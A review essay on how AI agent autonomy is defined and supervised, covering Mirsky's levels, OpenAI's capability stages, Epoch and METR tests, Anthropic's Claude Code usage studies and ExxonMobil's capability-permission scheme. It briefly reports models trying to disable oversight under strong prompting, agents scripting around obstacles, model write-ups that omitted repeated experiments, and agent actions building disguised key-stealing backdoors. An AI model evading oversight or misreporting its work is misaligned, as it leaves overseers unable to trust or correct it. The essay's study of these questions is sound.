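They give 12 arguments, which range from existential threat and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by unintended means) to job losses and blind trust. The most relevant evidence comes from tests where leading models tried to disable oversight after being strongly prompted to pursue a goal. This shows that models can act against human limits, at least under pressure. Their figures on AI incidents are weaker support. The OECD's count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose above 600 after ChatGPT's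 launch, but it comes from media reports about AI of all kinds, so it partly reflects wider use and closer press attention.

Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. One is that people slow progress down. They reply that removing people from the work would leave them without a meaningful contribution. Another is that AI could be built to be friendly to humans from the start. They respond that developers already try to do this, and that training a model to be helpful can conflict with training it to be harmless. A third is that there is nothing to worry about because an AI would have no rational reason to change its final goal. Adewumi and colleagues think that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence, and cite tests in which models appeared to do so. They leave developers and others to choose a form of oversight for each use. This is flexible, but it leaves "responsible"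 undefined, so a developer could claim that almost any check is enough.

### Knowing when to hand over

One form of oversight is for the agent to call a person when it needs one. On the scale from 0 to 5 in Mirsky's paper, this ability separates level 2 from level 3. A level 2 system works alone on well-defined parts of a task, like a robot vacuum that cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles. A level 3 system can also decide when to return control. For example, a surgical robot might stitch a wound by itself and call the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.

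Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used this scale in *Agents of Chaos* to describe six agents they ran for two weeks. The agents could send email, manage files and run commands on their own virtual machines, with no restrictions on their tools. They sometimes wrote scripts to get past obstacles, which matches the top row of Mitchell and colleagues' table. Yet Shapira and colleagues put them at level 2 on Mirsky's scale, because the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners.

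The agents did often request detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously, and people initiated most of what they did. But getting stuck and waiting doesn't count as level 3, which requires an agent to monitor its own limits and hand over in time. The rating is the researchers' judgment from an exploratory study with few agents, and Mirsky is a co-author. Faulty scheduling software may also have made the agents seem less autonomous than they were.

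Even so, the result supports part of Mitchell and colleagues' concern. An agent can be free to run almost any code and still fail to stop when it should. A developer can reduce that risk while still letting the agent write code, by requiring approval for certain commands. The agent then has to stop at those commands whether or not it detects the danger.

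## Capability, and how much autonomy people grant

OpenAI's roadmap ranks AI systems by what they can do, so a model's stage would be the same whether its user approved every command or none. By late 2026, AI had met the definition of a stage near the top of the roadmap, but people still supervised much of its work.

### The five stages

OpenAI's leaders presented the stages to employees at a company meeting in July 2024. Bloomberg reported them that week in a story that TechCentral republished. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the short definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. The table below draws on both articles.

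| Stage | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Come up with innovations, or aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

OpenAI told its employees that it was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the stages, and the company planned to share them with investors and others outside the company. It said it might change them after hearing from employees, investors and its board.

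Stage 3 comes closest to describing a level of autonomy, because an AI that spends several days on a task probably works for long stretches without its user. But an agent that stopped every few minutes for approval could also take actions for a user over several days. Similarly, an engineer could ask a stage 4 system for ideas and test each one personally. Axios pointed out at the time that none of the definitions mentions AI acting on its own initiative without human direction.

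Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, objected that AGI is missing from the list. She asked whether OpenAI would claim to have AGI at stage 4, stage 5 or later, and where superintelligence would go. The answer mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence at the time covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI also defines AGI as an "autonomous" system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If autonomy is a design decision, as Feng and colleagues argue, we can't tell from a system's capability stage whether it meets that definition.

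An AI may also reach the stages out of order. Many cafés and cleaning firms run without anyone who has a doctorate, so an AI might do the work of a simple organisation before it qualified as a Reasoner. An AI could also produce a new idea in one sitting without being able to work for days, which would make it an Innovator but not an Agent. In either case, people could no longer infer from the highest stage a system had met whether it had met the lower ones.

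### Where the stages stand in late 2026

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company planned to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says that by its own measurements it reached the intern goal on time. It defines an intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days.

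Unlike the 2024 stages, the intern goal includes human direction in its definition. The role of people is less clear for the 2028 researcher. Fortune (2026) reports that the system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI's post describes a researcher that can work "under human supervision", which is hard to reconcile with "fully autonomous" unless the supervision is very light.

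AI has already met the wording of stage 4. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total length or price, such as the cheapest way to join a group of towns by cable. The new algorithm finds one in time that grows only in proportion to the network's size, without making random choices.

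In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that researchers already had a randomised algorithm this fast and a deterministic one that was very slightly slower. Closing that gap had been a major open problem for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song credit the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, 6.2 Astra, working "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified, simplified and clarified the result.

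The models did much worse in a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the kind of chip used for AI, and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, which teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes.

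On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gains. But its technique slowed training significantly, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out.

Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in training. They still didn't fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty for the models was carrying out the research, not just thinking of the idea.

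The spanning-tree result and Epoch AI's test are compatible. The models Epoch AI tested were older than 6.2 Astra, which may explain some of the difference. The work also differed, because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, but a training method has to be tried in noisy experiments, where it is easier to mistake luck for progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also warns against judging AI research by tasks where success is easy to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports another example, in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful.

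AI can speed up research a good deal without doing all of it. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

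Stage 5 looks further away. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The two leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and *The Epoch Brief* summed up the result as "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). An organisation that relied on these models would still need someone to find and fix their mistakes.

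### How people supervise capable agents

By mid-August 2026, the agents used by OpenAI's research staff were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But over roughly the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

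The intervention figure is a little like a result from an assisted evaluation, except that nobody varied the amount of help. OpenAI takes it to mean that agents need significant steering to succeed at complex tasks. That is probably often true, but some researchers may have stepped in because they changed their minds or wanted to save time. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those with uncertain outcomes.

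Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks more closely at how users supervise their agents. The company studied whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. For agents that customers had built on its models, it could see only individual tool calls and could not reliably join them into sessions. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. Anthropic uses "autonomy" to mean how independently an agent works in a particular deployment, which depends on the model, the user and the product, whereas Feng and colleagues' definition covers only what the developer designed.

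A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It has declined somewhat since mid-January.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better capability wasn't the only cause and that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a better model may finish the same task sooner, which shortens turns. Claude Code was also gaining users quickly, so the later turns came partly from different people.

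Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure isn't directly comparable to a 45-minute turn, because METR measured how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the agent ran.

Claude Code asks for approval before every action by default, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

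This style of supervision doesn't fit neatly on the user-role scale. Someone who turns off approvals is no longer an L4 approver. But if they keep watching and redirecting the work, they aren't an L5 observer either, because an observer has only logs and an off-switch.

Experience may not explain why people's behaviour changes. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and Anthropic notes that they may take on harder tasks, which would need more correction. The default setting also pushes new users to approve each action.

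The model partly determines how often the agent stops. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), much as an L3 agent would. Anthropic trains its models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges they may ask unnecessary ones or stop at the wrong moments.

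Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a classifier to work out who made each decision. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, about five for novices and 12 for experts. The study probably understates how autonomously people use Claude Code overall, because it covers only interactive sessions and Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity.

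### Risk and autonomy in practice

Anthropic's February study also bears on Mitchell and colleagues' premise that risk grows as people give up control. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents on scales from 1 to 10. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged each group's scores, and few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy.

| Type of action | Risk | Autonomy |
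|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Building disguised backdoors to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

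Mitchell and colleagues could still be right despite these scores, because people may choose safe tasks for autonomous agents and supervise dangerous tasks more closely. Autonomy and risk could then look unrelated across all tasks even if less supervision made each task riskier. A routine health check can run unattended because a mistake would do little harm, but that doesn't mean an agent could safely handle medical records unattended.

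The risk score also omits part of what worries Mitchell and colleagues. It reflects how bad the consequences would be if an action went wrong, but not how likely a mistake is or whether anyone would catch it, so less supervision could make uncaught mistakes more common without changing the score. Because Claude scored each tool call separately, the study also can't detect harmless steps that combine into something harmful.

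The data suggest that people rarely give agents dangerous work without safeguards. About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. The true share of calls with human involvement may be lower, because Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none, or higher, because some customers may review work in ways that Anthropic can't see. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the results before using them.

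To test the premise properly, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks under different amounts of supervision and compare the harm. Usage data can't replace that experiment, because users choose which tasks to supervise.

### Rating capability and permission separately

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil decides how much supervision each of its AI agents needs. The approach uses one scale for what an agent can do, from C1 to C5, and another for how much autonomy the company allows it, from A1 to A5. At A1 the agent acts only when a person calls on it, and at A2 it gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 it pursues a goal without anyone supervising each step, and at A5 it makes operational decisions within policies that people have set.

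An agent's permission level cannot exceed its capability level, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. Reviewers then consider the possible damage, whether anyone can reverse it and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable, they lower the permission level. If it is still unacceptable at A1, the agent needs a redesign before the company can use it.

One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising program passes the work to specialised agents that locate the gap, diagnose its cause and start a repair job. Each specialised agent is C3 by itself, but the whole system is C4 because it can break a goal into steps and coordinate them.

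ExxonMobil runs this system at A3, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The main danger is that, without oversight, a backfill job, which fills in missing data, could corrupt other systems that use the data, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing power. A3 is acceptable because people can check the results against reliable records and reverse the repairs. The company could also run the system at A2, where it would recommend repairs for people to carry out, and its capability would still be C4.

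A second system helps engineers interpret reports from oil fields. It is rated C3, but ExxonMobil allows it only A2, because many physical changes to a well cannot be undone and engineers often have no independent record to check its advice against. The examples show how the company made its decisions, but Zheng and colleagues report no data on errors or harm for either system, so it is unclear whether the company set the permissions correctly.

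The ceiling is hard to justify for simple agents. Feng and colleagues describe a calculator agent that does sums all day without supervision. It would probably be C1 because it only returns results. That would limit it to A1 and require a person to start each task, even if mistakes in the sums would do little harm. Zheng and colleagues say elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom if its scope is tightly constrained, but their ceiling allows little of that freedom.
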